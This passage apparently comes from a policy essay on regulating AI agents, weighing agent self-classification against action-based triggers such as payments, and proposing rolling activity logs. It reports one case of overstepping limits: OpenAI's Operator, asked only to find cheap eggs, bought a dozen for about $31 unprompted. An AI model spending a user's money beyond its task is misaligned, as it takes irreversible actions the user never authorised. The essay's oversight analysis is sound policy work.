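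A company that classifies its own agents also has a reason to choose a low rung. A trading firm could call its agent "supervised" because an employee glances at a screen twice a day. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the discretion the EU's AI Act gives companies could weaken its constraints on agents. The CFTC has a partial solution. It compares brokers' reports with separate data from the exchanges and makes inquiries when the two don't match. A regulator could likewise compare the number of payments a bank received from an agent with the number an employee supposedly reviewed. An employee who approved 600 transfers in an hour probably didn't review them carefully.

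Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it, as money launderers do with cash deposits. Adding up the activity of all of an owner's agents makes this harder, but somebody then has to link the agents to their owner, which reduces the owner's privacy. That loss is easier to justify for a firm that trades millions than for a person who buys groceries and train tickets through several assistants.

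### Triggers tied to actions

A rule that applied to actions instead of agents could avoid many arguments about how to label agents. Any agent would have to meet certain requirements when it made a payment or contacted a stranger, whatever its developer called it. Chan and colleagues suggest several signs that an agent has significant influence, including large transactions, heavy use of computing power, many sub-agents and simultaneous connections to many physical systems.

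Some products already work this way. Staufer and colleagues found that several browser agents asked for approval only at risky steps such as logging in and paying, while some programming agents asked before editing files or running commands.

Other parties can check many of these triggers. A bank knows that it received a payment instruction, and a telephone company knows that someone placed a call, though they may not know that an agent was responsible. An outsider can hardly verify that an agent works at level 3. An action trigger also applies even when an agent exceeds its task. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen for about $31 without being asked to. The label "search assistant" would then have been wrong, but a rule for payments would have applied if it covered small amounts. A rule with a €300 threshold would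 have missed the purchase.

Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. Payments are fairly easy to define, but "contacting people" could include anything from a sales call to a calendar invitation. Some harms also involve no distinctive action. An agent could give a patient bad advice or rank job applicants unfairly without paying or contacting anyone, so rules based on use, like those in the EU's AI Act, would still be needed.

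A record that starts at the payment would also miss much of the explanation. If the travel assistant began recording only when it reached the airline's checkout, the start-up would learn which Friday it had booked but not why. The assistant could instead store its last 24 hours of activity on the traveller's device, continually deleting anything older. When it paid for the flight, it would save the part that led to the purchase. If it bought nothing, the whole record would be gone by the next day.
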